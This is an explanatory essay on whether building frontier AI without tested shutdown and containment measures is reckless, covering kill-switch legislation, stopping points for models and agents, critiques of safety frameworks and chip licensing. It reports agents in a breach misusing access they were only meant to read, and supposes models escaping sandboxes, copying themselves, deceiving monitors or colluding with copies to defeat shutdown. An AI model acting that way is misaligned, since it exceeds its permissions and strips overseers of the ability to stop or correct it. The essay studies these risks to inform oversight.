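# Is it reckless to develop frontier AI without tested shutdown and containment measures?

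## What there is to shut down, and what the charge of recklessness claims

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system near the limit of what anyone can currently build. The companies that train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, are called frontier developers. Whether these companies can reliably stop what they have built was for years a question for specialists, but in 2026 it reached legislatures. In July, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would require large developers to keep the technical ability to shut their models down. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told a panel of experts to consider a kill switch for advanced AI, nearly two years after he vetoed a state bill that would have required one (The Indian Express, 2026).

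Some critics say it is reckless to build frontier AI without a tested way to stop or contain it. Others reply that an AI shutdown switch is hypothetical, either because nobody has built and tried one or because nobody can. A third group says current safety practices protect the public well enough. The three groups often argue about different things, partly because "shutting down an AI" can mean several different physical acts.

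### The physical make-up of a frontier model

A model is made in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips process text, images and code for weeks or months, adjusting a very large set of numbers until the system responds well. These numbers, called the model weights, are the finished product. Kimi K3, an openly published model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers), according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the file at 1.56 terabytes, small enough to fit on one large hard disk.

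The file does nothing by itself. To use it, an operator copies it to a server, loads it into the memory of the server's chips and sends it requests, a process engineers call inference. One loaded copy can serve many users at once, and a popular service runs many loaded copies in several data centres. Amazon, for instance, sells access to other companies' models through a cloud service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon keeps a separate account for each model provider in every region where Bedrock operates, and copies the provider's software into that account, which the provider cannot access.

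The AI system named in a news story is a file with many copies, which handle many conversations and tasks at once. Switching off a server stops the work on that server but leaves the file and all the other copies intact.

Some of those tasks belong to agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies define agentic systems as ones that rely on an AI model to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and take actions. The model only produces output. Ordinary software sends it a description of the task, reads its output and carries out any command in it, such as running a search, executing a line of code or sending an email. The software then returns the result to the model and repeats the cycle, sometimes hundreds of times. It also holds credentials, the passwords and keys that open mailboxes, databases or payment systems.

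An operator can therefore interrupt an agent at the model's server, in the surrounding software, or by cancelling the agent's credentials. Halting the surrounding software alone may not be enough. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised in August that emergency controls may also need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models, according to Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*. These measures don't undo what an agent has already done. If it has sent a payment instruction to another system, the instruction may remain in effect after the agent is stopped, according to the same article.

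### Four things to stop, and who could stop them

The developer can stop a training run because it owns or rents the chips the run uses. Developers save snapshots of the weights during training, so a halted run can usually resume later, and stopping mainly causes delay and leaves hardware idle. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused two weeks of deployment-focused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and was holding back its largest planned run, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The House bill does not name training runs. It would require the ability to stop inference, end or suspend users' access, and shut the technology down.

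Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before any release. Here too the developer can stop the model, but outsiders can see much less because they may not know it exists. Internal models may also lack safeguards that protect the public product. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal-only research model working under reduced safeguards mainly drove the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

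Once a model is deployed publicly, more people have some means of stopping it. A developer that controls the servers can stop them fairly easily. Cutting the power or the network connection may be enough, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* When a cloud company hosts the model, that company controls the machines. Amazon's arrangement suggests that a developer wanting its model off Bedrock at once would need Amazon to act. Customers can stop the agents they run themselves, for example by revoking an agent's access to particular resources, a measure described in IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*. The same article raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer shuts down AI that is built into a firm's business software. Under the House bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could also order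 a shutdown after certain incidents.

Nobody can switch off every copy of a model once some are outside the developer's control, because each holder can switch off only their own. Some of these copies exist because the developer published the weights for anyone to download, as Moonshot AI did with its open weights. Others could be stolen. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, says that released models cannot be recalled, and that users can get round the built-in safeguards by retraining the model or by crafting requests that defeat them. Defenders who know where a copy is running can try to isolate it, but Vermeer told Hall that doing so worldwide would be "an almost impossible thing to do".

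A company may have an excellent way of suspending customers' access but a poor way of halting an experiment in its own laboratory. A claim that "AI can be turned off", or that it cannot, is therefore too vague to assess until the speaker says what would be turned off.

### Containment, shutdown and control over release

Containment means keeping a model within a set environment. One example is a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, that blocks every network connection except those on an approved list. The NCSC recommends denying connections by default where possible, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. According to DIGIT, the agency describes four levels of network restriction, from unrestricted access to an on-site model with no external network. The NCSC also warns that an agent might find a weakness in the sandbox and get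 out.

A shutdown mechanism, often called a kill switch, is the technical means and the authority to halt a model's training, its use or both. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) describes a product called a kill switch from Salesforce's MuleSoft division. It lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account, and it blocks the credentials that the agent needs. The product supplies the technical means, but someone still needs permission to use it and has to know they have that permission.

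Deployment control is the developer's power over who may use a model and for what. The developer keeps this power by running the model on servers it controls, and loses it by publishing the weights. Developers routinely use it to suspend the accounts of customers who try to write malware. A cloud host can share this power. Amazon, for example, stores all traffic to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, for up to 30 days to detect abuse, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

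Gradual release means giving access to a few users first and widening it as evidence of safety accumulates. According to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to let the government examine the cyber capabilities of advanced models up to 30 days before wider release. This is a limited form of gradual release. Participation is voluntary, and early examination protects the public only if a bad result can delay the launch.

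"Shutdown" can also mean either an orderly stop or an emergency stop, as on an industrial lathe. In an orderly shutdown, the operator lets the cut finish, draws back the tool and lets the spindle slow down, without damaging the machine or the metal. The red emergency button stops everything as fast as possible, even if this damages the machine. Its designers make it simple enough for a panicked bystander to use, and in a well-designed circuit a broken wire stops the machine instead of disabling the button. Engineers treat the button as a supplement to fixed guards because it helps only if someone notices the danger in time.

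For an AI service, the emergency stop would mean cutting power or revoking all credentials at once and leaving work half-finished. The orderly version would slow the service, disable particular capabilities, or move the operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier model. The House bill lists all of these as graduated measures. The Indian Express noted that abruptly switching off AI systems could disrupt daily life because power grids and financial systems are so interconnected. Nobody may therefore dare to use an emergency stop, even if it is technically easy.

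The lathe comparison also has a limit. A factory has "one big switch", Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley told Hall, whereas for AI the idea is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality." He suggests building something like the fail-safe circuit into data-centre chips, so that they would work only while a message from the authorities kept arriving, perhaps every minute. Even then, shutting down an AI would not be as simple as switching off a lathe, because the model's weights can be in many places.

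### The charge in five premises

In ordinary use, which the legal test makes more exact, people are reckless if they knowingly run a serious risk to others without adequate justification. The charge against frontier developers then needs five premises:

1. Frontier systems could cause catastrophic harm by escaping control.
2. Developers know this.
3. Tested shutdown and containment measures would reduce the risk at acceptable cost.
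4. Developers lack such measures.
5. Neither their other safeguards nor the benefits of the technology make up for the lack.

If all five hold, the conclusion follows. The argument fails if any one is rejected, although a critic might still have other grounds for calling the companies reckless.

The charge of recklessness depends heavily on what counts as catastrophic. The House bill would trigger emergency powers when a model's unintended conduct kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. It also covers loss of control without that level of harm, such as a model subverting its own shutdown mechanism or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Many people who worry about these systems mean the end of humanity. Harm on the bill's scale is easier to believe in, but it makes AI comparable to other hazardous industries, where large benefits routinely justify some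 risk of accidents. Hardly any benefit seems large enough to justify risking the end of humanity, but the critic has to show that this danger is real.

The premise that developers know about the possible danger is probably the easiest to grant. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) counts representatives of the laboratories among those who have voiced concern about catastrophic outcomes. According to Scribner, several Anthropic researchers warned in September that AI acting outside human control could end up destroying humanity. Such warnings do not prove that the danger exists, but they make it hard for a company to claim it was unaware of the possibility.

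The premise about tested measures contains two claims, that the measures would work and that their benefits would outweigh their drawbacks. Lieu argues for preparing in advance because "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." The drawbacks are disruption and the possibility that hackers could seize the switch. Here, a measure counts as tested only if someone has exercised it under realistic conditions and recorded the result. Publishing a containment plan, a protocol written in advance that says which permissions staff will revoke and when they will take a model offline, is not enough.

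The three camps divide over the premises roughly as follows.

| Premise | "Development is reckless" | "A shutdown switch is hypothetical" | "Present practice is adequate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape could be catastrophic | Accepts | Can accept or reject | Accepts the possibility, but thinks present safeguards keep the risk low |
| Developers know this | Accepts | Can accept | Accepts, and cites their precautions as proof |
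| Tested measures would reduce the risk at acceptable cost | Accepts | Denies it if no switch can work; calls it unproven if none has had a trial | Accepts it for targeted controls, doubts it for a single switch |
| Developers lack them | Accepts | Accepts | Denies it in part, pointing to control over their own servers |
| Nothing else makes up for the lack | Accepts | Takes no common view | Denies |

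The middle column contains two different opinions. One is that nobody has yet built and tested a shutdown switch, and the other is that nobody can build one that works. The natural response to the first is to build a switch and test it, and critics of the developers would agree. If the second is true, a developer is hardly at fault for lacking a switch. But anyone who makes that defence, and also accepts that escape could be catastrophic and that developers know it, gives the critics a reason to say that the companies should not build such systems at all.

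The defenders' answer is strongest for models that the public reaches through a developer's servers, where the company can suspend users and widen access slowly. Neither measure governs a prototype that only the company's staff use. If a developer releases a model's weights openly, the charge of recklessness applies to the decision to publish, because the developer can't hold anything back after that.

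## The case that developing without tested safeguards is reckless

Few of the best-known critics use the word "reckless". Newport, a computer scientist, does, although he thinks superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything, is nowhere near. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he wrote of the Hugging Face breach that "The experiments OpenAI ran were reckless." In his account, OpenAI took an ordinary kind of agent, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran many copies with poor containment, because it badly wanted progress on a hacking test. He compares this to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one gets through without crashing.

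In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer expect that an honest estimate of the total risk would expose "the recklessness of continued scaling", meaning the training of ever more capable models. Their essay is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, but the views are their own and not the institute's.

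The most widely read version of the charge came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a training run, for three years at Anthropic and OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a thread on X, which CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes. He wrote that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and called joining the race "a hubristic gamble". The phrase "racing recklessly" is Mint's paraphrase, from *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

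Coxon had little to gain from exaggerating. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would have to "cut corners" later. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend (alignment), publicly agreed with much of the thread. According to Fortune (2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence.

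Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck News, correctly objected that Coxon had revealed no inside information and that his complaint was "not specific company wrongdoing" (Fortune, 2026). Coxon and Hubinger help to show that developers know of the possible danger, but they offer no evidence on whether Anthropic could stop one of its models in an emergency.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, blames governments at least as much as companies. In The Straits Times' *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, he called it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private firms "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". He believes the companies' chief executives would like to disarm but cannot do so alone, because their investors would fire them.

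The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act use milder language. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) wrote that too many of the new machines have "a gas pedal and no brake". His co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, spoke of stewardship. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), an August op-ed on Lieu's website, comes closer to an accusation by describing companies as racing to build "powerful technology they cannot control".

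### Why the safeguard should come first

These critics disagree about how bad things could get, but they draw on the same four arguments.

One argument is that a company waiting for an alarming test result before it builds safeguards may already be running the model it needed protection from. Developers look for dangerous capabilities with evaluations, which are sets of test tasks. A model that fails a task may still have the capability, because better instructions or further training may bring it out. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from their agents in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

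Critics disagree about how early safeguards must be in place. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wants no advanced model deployed "without a reliable off switch", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Coxon wants a stricter condition met before training begins. He challenged his fellow researchers over starting a training run for a superintelligent model "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". If "deployed" means released to customers, Carson's rule would not have applied to the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, which was for internal use only.

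Another argument is that a loss of control may be irreversible. Most industries learned safety from their accidents. Collman and colleagues point out that people drove mass-produced cars for more than fifty years before anyone invented the three-point seat belt. Many died as a result, but a car crash has a limited number of victims, so society survived to learn from the deaths, whereas nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that people control an irreversible decision only if they can stop it beforehand.

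The argument is much weaker for smaller accidents. OpenAI's agents did real damage at Hugging Face, but people could repair it and learn from it, and Coxon himself thinks such "warning shots" have made American companies more likely to agree with each other to slow down. He also told CNN that "Right now there's no risk of extinction" from existing models, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. But nobody knows at what point accidents stop being survivable. A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly warned in September that stopping one incident gives no assurance that more capable systems can be controlled, as Rosenbacke and colleagues report.

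The third worry is that operators would have to improvise a shutdown. An agent can take thousands of actions while they look for the person with authority to stop it. Someone then has to decide which credentials to revoke and which customers will lose a service they depend on. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this with a stock exchange, which halts trading when prices cross a level fixed in advance, so nobody has to decide in a panic. They say that an authority to stop that nobody has used or tested "is a claim, not a fact", so they want an independent observer to watch it being exercised.

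Lieu's own example provides little evidence about whether an unprepared company would fail to stop its own model. In June the Commerce Department used an export control directive to get Anthropic's two most powerful models taken offline. The models did go offline, though Lieu complains that the government had to improvise with a "blunt trade instrument". The need to improvise is a reason to give officials better tools.

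The last argument is that the burden of proof should fall on the company. People outside it carry much of the risk without having agreed to it, while the company has most of the information and expects much of the profit. In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), Russell said he would require companies building such systems to prove that the technology is safe and benefits people. He admitted that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aeroplane. Coxon similarly says that hurrying through alignment should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available".

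Collman and colleagues ask a company to state its own estimate of the risk, the level of risk it is willing to accept, and how it arrived at both. A company could supply all of this, but a literal demand for proof of safety would stop almost any new technology, because nobody can prove that a technology has no unforeseen dangers.

### The MIRI critique of safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Collman and colleagues read five: OpenAI's from December 2023; Google DeepMind's, Meta's and xAI's from February 2025; and Anthropic's from March 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so some details below are out of date.

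The critique judges the documents like a plan for crossing a minefield. The walkers should avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and have some way of not stepping on those they still can't detect. The companies do best at avoiding known dangers, and Anthropic and DeepMind also publish research that improves detection. The critique finds almost nothing in the documents that would protect against undetected dangers.

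In their view, a proper framework would include estimates of how likely the company is to leave a dangerous capability off its list, how likely its tests are to miss one that is on the list, how likely its protections are to fail, and how much risk remains overall. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three steps fails one time in ten. All three would succeed about 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so roughly 27 percent of dangerous capabilities would get through. A company that counted only failures of its protections against the dangers it had found would put the figure at 10 percent.

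Much of the critique is a close reading of the companies' frameworks. DeepMind's describes protections for models that "pose risks of severe harm". Collman and colleagues think the words "we assess to" are missing before "pose". Without them, the text doesn't account for a dangerous model that passed the tests. OpenAI's framework let the company investigate and overrule an alarming result but gave it no way to discover a falsely reassuring one. Under Meta's framework, the company considered a catastrophe only if its staff could trace a path to it and simulate the scenario.

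Anthropic's policy set standards for deployment and security but none for training, even though Anthropic knew that training itself could be dangerous. It also left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the capability was too poorly understood. Yet the same policy promised a compelling case that none of the threats left unevaluated posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues reply that a poorly understood danger calls for an estimate with a wide range, and that leaving it out amounts to estimating the risk at zero.

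Their questions to DeepMind are the most relevant to shutdown. DeepMind's framework proposed automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning to detect whether it is deceiving its operators. Collman and colleagues ask what the company would do after a warning, and how quickly. They also doubt the monitor, because the model may outwit a weaker AI or collude with another copy of itself. Where DeepMind's protections might not be enough, its response plan "may" include putting work on hold, which leaves the company free to carry on.

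By comparison, Collman and colleagues write, NASA often publishes both its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would halt. NASA's engineers have test records and physical models to work from, and an AI company has much less. Collman and colleagues accept that an early estimate might be a guess, but they still prefer publishing it to saying nothing, because a company should act very differently at a 20 percent chance of disaster than at 0.2 percent.

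They believe that if anyone builds a superintelligence with today's understanding, the most likely result is disaster, and they do not expect engineers at any of the companies to devise adequate protections against a misaligned one. They add that readers need not share this view to see the gaps. That is true of the gaps themselves, because anyone can check the five documents for an estimate of total risk or a stated limit on acceptable risk.

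The lack of a risk estimate does not by itself establish "the recklessness of continued scaling", because an unknown risk may be small. Hubinger's figure gives some reason to fear that the risk is large, but it is one employee's personal estimate for AI as a whole and does not isolate what Anthropic's own work adds. The essay's standard for success also assumes the worst case, since it requires developers to prevent every catastrophic error, everywhere and forever. That is reasonable if a single error could end humanity, but not for accidents on the scale that the House bill covers.

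### Critics whom a working switch would satisfy, and critics whom it would not

Newport thinks companies can avoid the harms if they follow "common-sense research safety protocols" and concentrate on useful products, though he no longer trusts them to do so without outside intervention. Lieu wants people to be able to turn a model off when it goes wrong. Some of the bill's supporters also say the switch would be good for business. Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network argues that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will release products faster and win customers. If a company repeatedly showed, under realistic conditions, that it could stop its models, these critics would lose most of their case against it.

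A successful shutdown drill on this year's model would not satisfy Collman and colleagues or Coxon, because they expect a later model to understand the drill and plan around it. They expect a capable enough system to make the switch useless before anyone uses it, for instance by copying itself elsewhere or hiding what it is doing. Coxon wants companies and governments to agree to slow down, perhaps with "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Collman and colleagues want developers to stop if they cannot justify the risk.

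Some supporters of the switch think it is not enough. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a campaign group, backs the House bill as "a great step in the right direction" but says superintelligence needs further work. Russell's position is also compatible with treating a tested shutdown mechanism as one piece of evidence in a much larger proof of safety.

### Does one missing measure make the whole unsafe?

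Hardly anyone calls airlines reckless for not carrying passenger parachutes, because spare engines, inspections and trained pilots make flying safe enough without them. A developer can similarly argue that restricted access, monitoring and slow release protect the public even if nobody has rehearsed a full shutdown. According to The Indian Express (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC that most AI companies already have ways to shut down their systems, although he thinks the law may need to require them. In the same article, veteran security researcher Gary McGraw blames the Hugging Face incident on a "very badly engineered" sandbox, which would make a better sandbox the remedy.

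Critics reply that decades of flights have shown that airliners are safe without parachutes, while no developer has such a record for systems more capable than today's. An emergency stop also differs from the other safety measures because it is meant for failures that the designers of those measures did not foresee.

The other measures may also fail together. If a company has three protections that each fail one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all three fail together only once in a thousand times. But a company may use the same evaluations to decide how closely to monitor a model, how tightly to isolate it and how slowly to release it. If those evaluations miss a dangerous capability one time in ten, all three protections may be too weak at once, and the chance of that is closer to one in ten. A developer who says the other layers make up for the missing one should be able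 to show that they don't share a weakness. Collman and colleagues found no such calculation in any of the five frameworks.

This is a good reply for Lieu or Newport, who think a stop would work, but it is awkward for anyone who expects a superintelligence to defeat every off switch, because on that view a tested one would fail too.

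## The case that an AI shutdown switch is hypothetical

When people call an AI shutdown switch hypothetical, some mean that nobody has built an adequate one. Others mean that nobody can build one, because AI systems run in too many places at once. Still others mean that nobody can test one in advance against a system able to resist it. People often conflate these claims, but they depend on different evidence and require different remedies.

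### Unbuilt, impossible or untestable

The claim that nobody has built an adequate switch has the most support. Scribner writes that "there's no actual red button that can shut off AI." For *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, read the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The frameworks provide for delaying development or withholding a release, but Perez found nothing in them about halting a model that is already running. The companies' customers seem to be no better prepared. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks. It found that 79 percent of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60 percent Kiteworks had predicted.

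A switch may still be possible. Vermeer, the RAND scientist, gave Hall the simpler explanation that companies have little incentive to use a switch, even where one is trivial to build, because they would lose money and fall behind competitors during a shutdown.

People who say nobody can build a switch usually cite how widely AI has spread. In NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, Thierry Poibeau of the French National Centre for Scientific Research points to the enormous number of companies and programs involved and says, "There's no single person who controls AI as a whole." Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI is on phones, laptops and networks, and "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down." They are right about AI as a whole, but hardly anyone proposes shutting all of it down. The House bill would require each large developer to be able to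 stop its own models, which is a much smaller task.

Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, argues in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that a shutdown switch could fail even against a single agent, because the software around the model (the harness) can be as short as 20 or 30 lines of code and can run anywhere. If OpenAI cuts it off, it can connect to Anthropic, then to another American company, then to a Chinese one. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would be certain to work.

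He thinks the danger lies in the harness, because a model without one cannot be rogue. Coxon and Collman's group fear the model itself. They think a harness that switches to a different model has lost its most dangerous part. A harness also needs a capable model to do much harm, and few companies serve the best ones. If all of them refused to serve it, the harness would have to rely on openly published models. Getting rival companies in several countries to do this together would be hard, but it would be less drastic than turning off the internet.

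The claim that nobody can test a switch in advance is harder to answer. According to Scribner, researchers do not yet know whether humans can stop a system designed to evade them. Coxon and Collman's group expect a later model to plan around any drill. Perez adds that a more capable system may attempt only what it expects to get away with, so a drop in alarming incidents could mean people are noticing less.

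Much of a shutdown mechanism can still be tested, because it does not depend on the model's goals. Perez explains that a model's plan to avoid shutdown takes effect only if a conventional program carries it out. A company can check today whether cancelling a password closes an account, whichever model is using it, but not whether a future model will already have obtained a second password that nobody knows about.

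### What a stop has to reach

The quickest way to stop a model is to block user access. The developer can suspend one customer or all of them, but the model stays loaded on its servers, and the developer's own staff may still be using it. Blocking can also cut off more users than necessary. In June, Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality.

The running instances, which are the copies of the model loaded on servers, come next. Once the operator stops them, the model produces no more output, but instructions it has already issued may still be carried out.

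Cancelling an AI agent's credentials is harder than closing a departing employee's accounts, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). An agent may need to lose its access because it has finished a task, someone has changed its model or instructions, or an attacker has planted false information in its memory. It may also have gained powers that nobody reviewed. For example, if the operator of a connected tool adds a payment function, an agent approved only to read a calendar through that tool may become able to spend money.

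Agents can also start other agents and pass their access on to them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports the legal scholar Noam Kolt's warning that stopping an agent may mean intervening on each of its sub-agents. The paper proposes that cancelling one credential should automatically cancel every credential derived from it, directly or indirectly. This would work whether or not the agents cooperated, but it would not cancel access gained in other ways, such as a password that an agent had found in somebody's email.

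Processes that an agent has started elsewhere may keep running without it. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, gives the example of an AI system that spreads a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Defenders would have to stop every copy at the same time, "device by device by device", he told AFP in the NDTV article.

Backup systems can accidentally undo a shutdown. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) notes that data centres have systems to save their workloads in an outage. Engineers want a service to restart automatically when a server fails, but the recovery software may not distinguish a failure from a deliberate shutdown. The operator has to disable the automatic recovery as well.

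Once a copy of a model's weights gets out, the developer can't control it, so any protection has to be in place beforehand. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) suggests better security, limits on open release, and models that run only on particular hardware.

The chips and the power supply are the lowest level. Cutting the power stops everything on those machines, whatever the software does. It may also corrupt the logs that investigators need, and Perez points out that it does not undo messages, orders or changes to records elsewhere. After the Hugging Face breach, he added the channel through which agents communicate with each other, a site his list had missed. OpenAI's agents had used a shared store of software components that they were only supposed to read.

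### An agent at three sites

Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to restock its warehouse. The model runs in the developer's data centre, and the harness runs on a cloud server that the wholesaler rents. The agent has set up an hourly standing order on a supplier's system. One night the agent misreads the stock figures and starts buying far too much.

| Action | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
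| The developer blocks the wholesaler's account | The model's replies | The harness keeps running and may switch to another company's model; the standing order repeats |
| The wholesaler shuts down its cloud server | The harness | The standing order repeats; a backup may start the harness again |
| The supplier deletes the standing order | The hourly purchases | The agent still has its login and can create the order again |
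| All three act together | All new purchases, unless a backup restarts the harness | Lorries already on the road and payments the bank has already accepted |

In this example, an ordinary setting that makes the harness retry after an error is enough to defeat a partial stop, even though the agent is not resisting.

The order of the steps matters too. The wholesaler should first cancel the agent's login at the supplier, so the agent cannot place new orders, then delete the standing order and shut down the harness. If an employee starts by cutting the power to the cloud server, the wholesaler may lose the only record of the standing order, and nobody will know to ring the supplier.

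A developer can stop an agent much more easily when testing it inside its own company, because the developer controls both the model and the harness. That advantage disappears once the agent gets into somebody else's systems. In July, Hugging Face had to stop the intrusion from its own side, without knowing where it came from.

### Perez's theory of stopping

Perez thinks the phrase "kill switch" makes stopping an AI look like a mechanical, on-or-off act. He instead describes it as a practice that needs rules and institutions as well as equipment, and analyses it along four dimensions. "Technical affordances" are what people can physically interrupt, at which point, how quickly and with what side effects. "Interruption authority" is who may order a stop and under what conditions. "Epistemic triggers" are the evidence that justifies a stop. "Epistemic standing" is whose knowledge counts in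 the decision.

He applies these to four models, beginning with the escalator. Anyone can see the danger, anyone may press the red button, and pressing it is usually safe. But in February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later.

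A process plant, such as a refinery, is harder to shut down safely because an abrupt stop can cause the explosion or toxic leak it was meant to prevent. The plant's designers therefore set the order of the shutdown steps in advance. Sensors close valves automatically when pressure or temperature crosses a limit, and trained operators follow written procedures. The person who notices a danger may not have the authority to act on it. After a refinery fire in Richmond in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge order one.

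The difficulty in stopping a train is coordination. Passengers know what is happening in the carriage and may pull the alarm, but the driver has to decide where to stop, and the controllers, who know what is happening on the line, have to protect the trains behind.

According to Perez, agentic AI combines all these difficulties and may also work against attempts to stop it. The developer, the customer and the cloud company can each halt only part of the system. The evidence is scattered among them, and the AI may have tampered with it.

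Several people Hall interviewed share his dislike of the metaphor. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School prefers "an ecosystem of actions" that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, and says companies without the right policies have "no prayer". Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute calls the idea of a single switch "reductive". Klaassen and Frazier say it is "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified.

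These critics are right that equipment alone is not enough, but that does not make a simple switch a bad idea. Davis station already had a stop button, and the transit authority responded to McCluskey's death with a campaign reminding riders to use it. In July the same escalator trapped a second person, and this time it was stopped within about two minutes. One case cannot prove that the campaign worked, but it suggests that a simple button and good instructions can complement each other.

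Perez wants the companies at each site to maintain a way of stopping their own part, and everyone to prepare fallbacks that do not depend on AI in case the stop fails. He does not conclude that stopping AI is hopeless, but in most of the AI incidents he surveyed, nobody stopped the system, which is a reason to take both parts of his proposal seriously.

### Chips that need permission to run

The most ambitious proposal for a wider shutdown switch would build it into the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a scheme called offline licensing, in which each licence is a cryptographic key that unlocks a set amount of computation on a chip. When the chip has used up that amount, it shuts down or slows until its operator obtains a new licence.

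This reverses the usual default, because a runaway system stops when the authority declines to renew its licence, without anyone having to find it or send it a command. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the scheme a "pause button" that governments or international bodies could use even after companies had installed the chips.

The delay depends on how long each licence lasts. If licences last a week and trouble starts at a random moment, the system will run for another three and a half days on average before its licence expires. Requiring a signal every minute, as Nitzberg proposes, would allow a much faster stop, but it would also make false stops more frequent, because a broken connection to the authority could shut down a hospital's software within a minute.

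One of two proposed designs uses firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimated that existing chips could support licensing within a year if they could verify their firmware, block the reinstallation of older versions, and store data securely when switched off. Public documentation suggested that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already had all three features. Attackers might still defeat the lock, though they could need expensive equipment and might struggle to repeat the attack on thousands of chips.

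The other design is for chips that manufacturers have yet to make. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), by James Petrie, proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip. Each block would check the chip's licence separately and stop essential operations if the licence had expired, so an attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one. The blocks would also generate random numbers for the check, so that nobody could reuse an old licence.

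How much of this technology exists depends partly on how it is defined. Scribner reports that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that proposed licensed chips in 2024, says versions of it already exist but need hardening against sophisticated attacks. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues at MIRI gave hardware controls on chip use their lowest readiness rating, which means that even working prototypes are lacking. The two judgements are compatible if existing features can stop an ordinary customer but not a determined government. A global switch would need to work against a determined government.

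Barnett and colleagues assess 35 measures, which cover more than chip licensing. They rate many of them "high", meaning that no technological hurdle stands in the way. These include tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, and restricting chips at the data centre itself, for instance with local kill switches. They rate protecting model weights from theft "medium", because it would still take significant effort, and models that run only on approved hardware "low".

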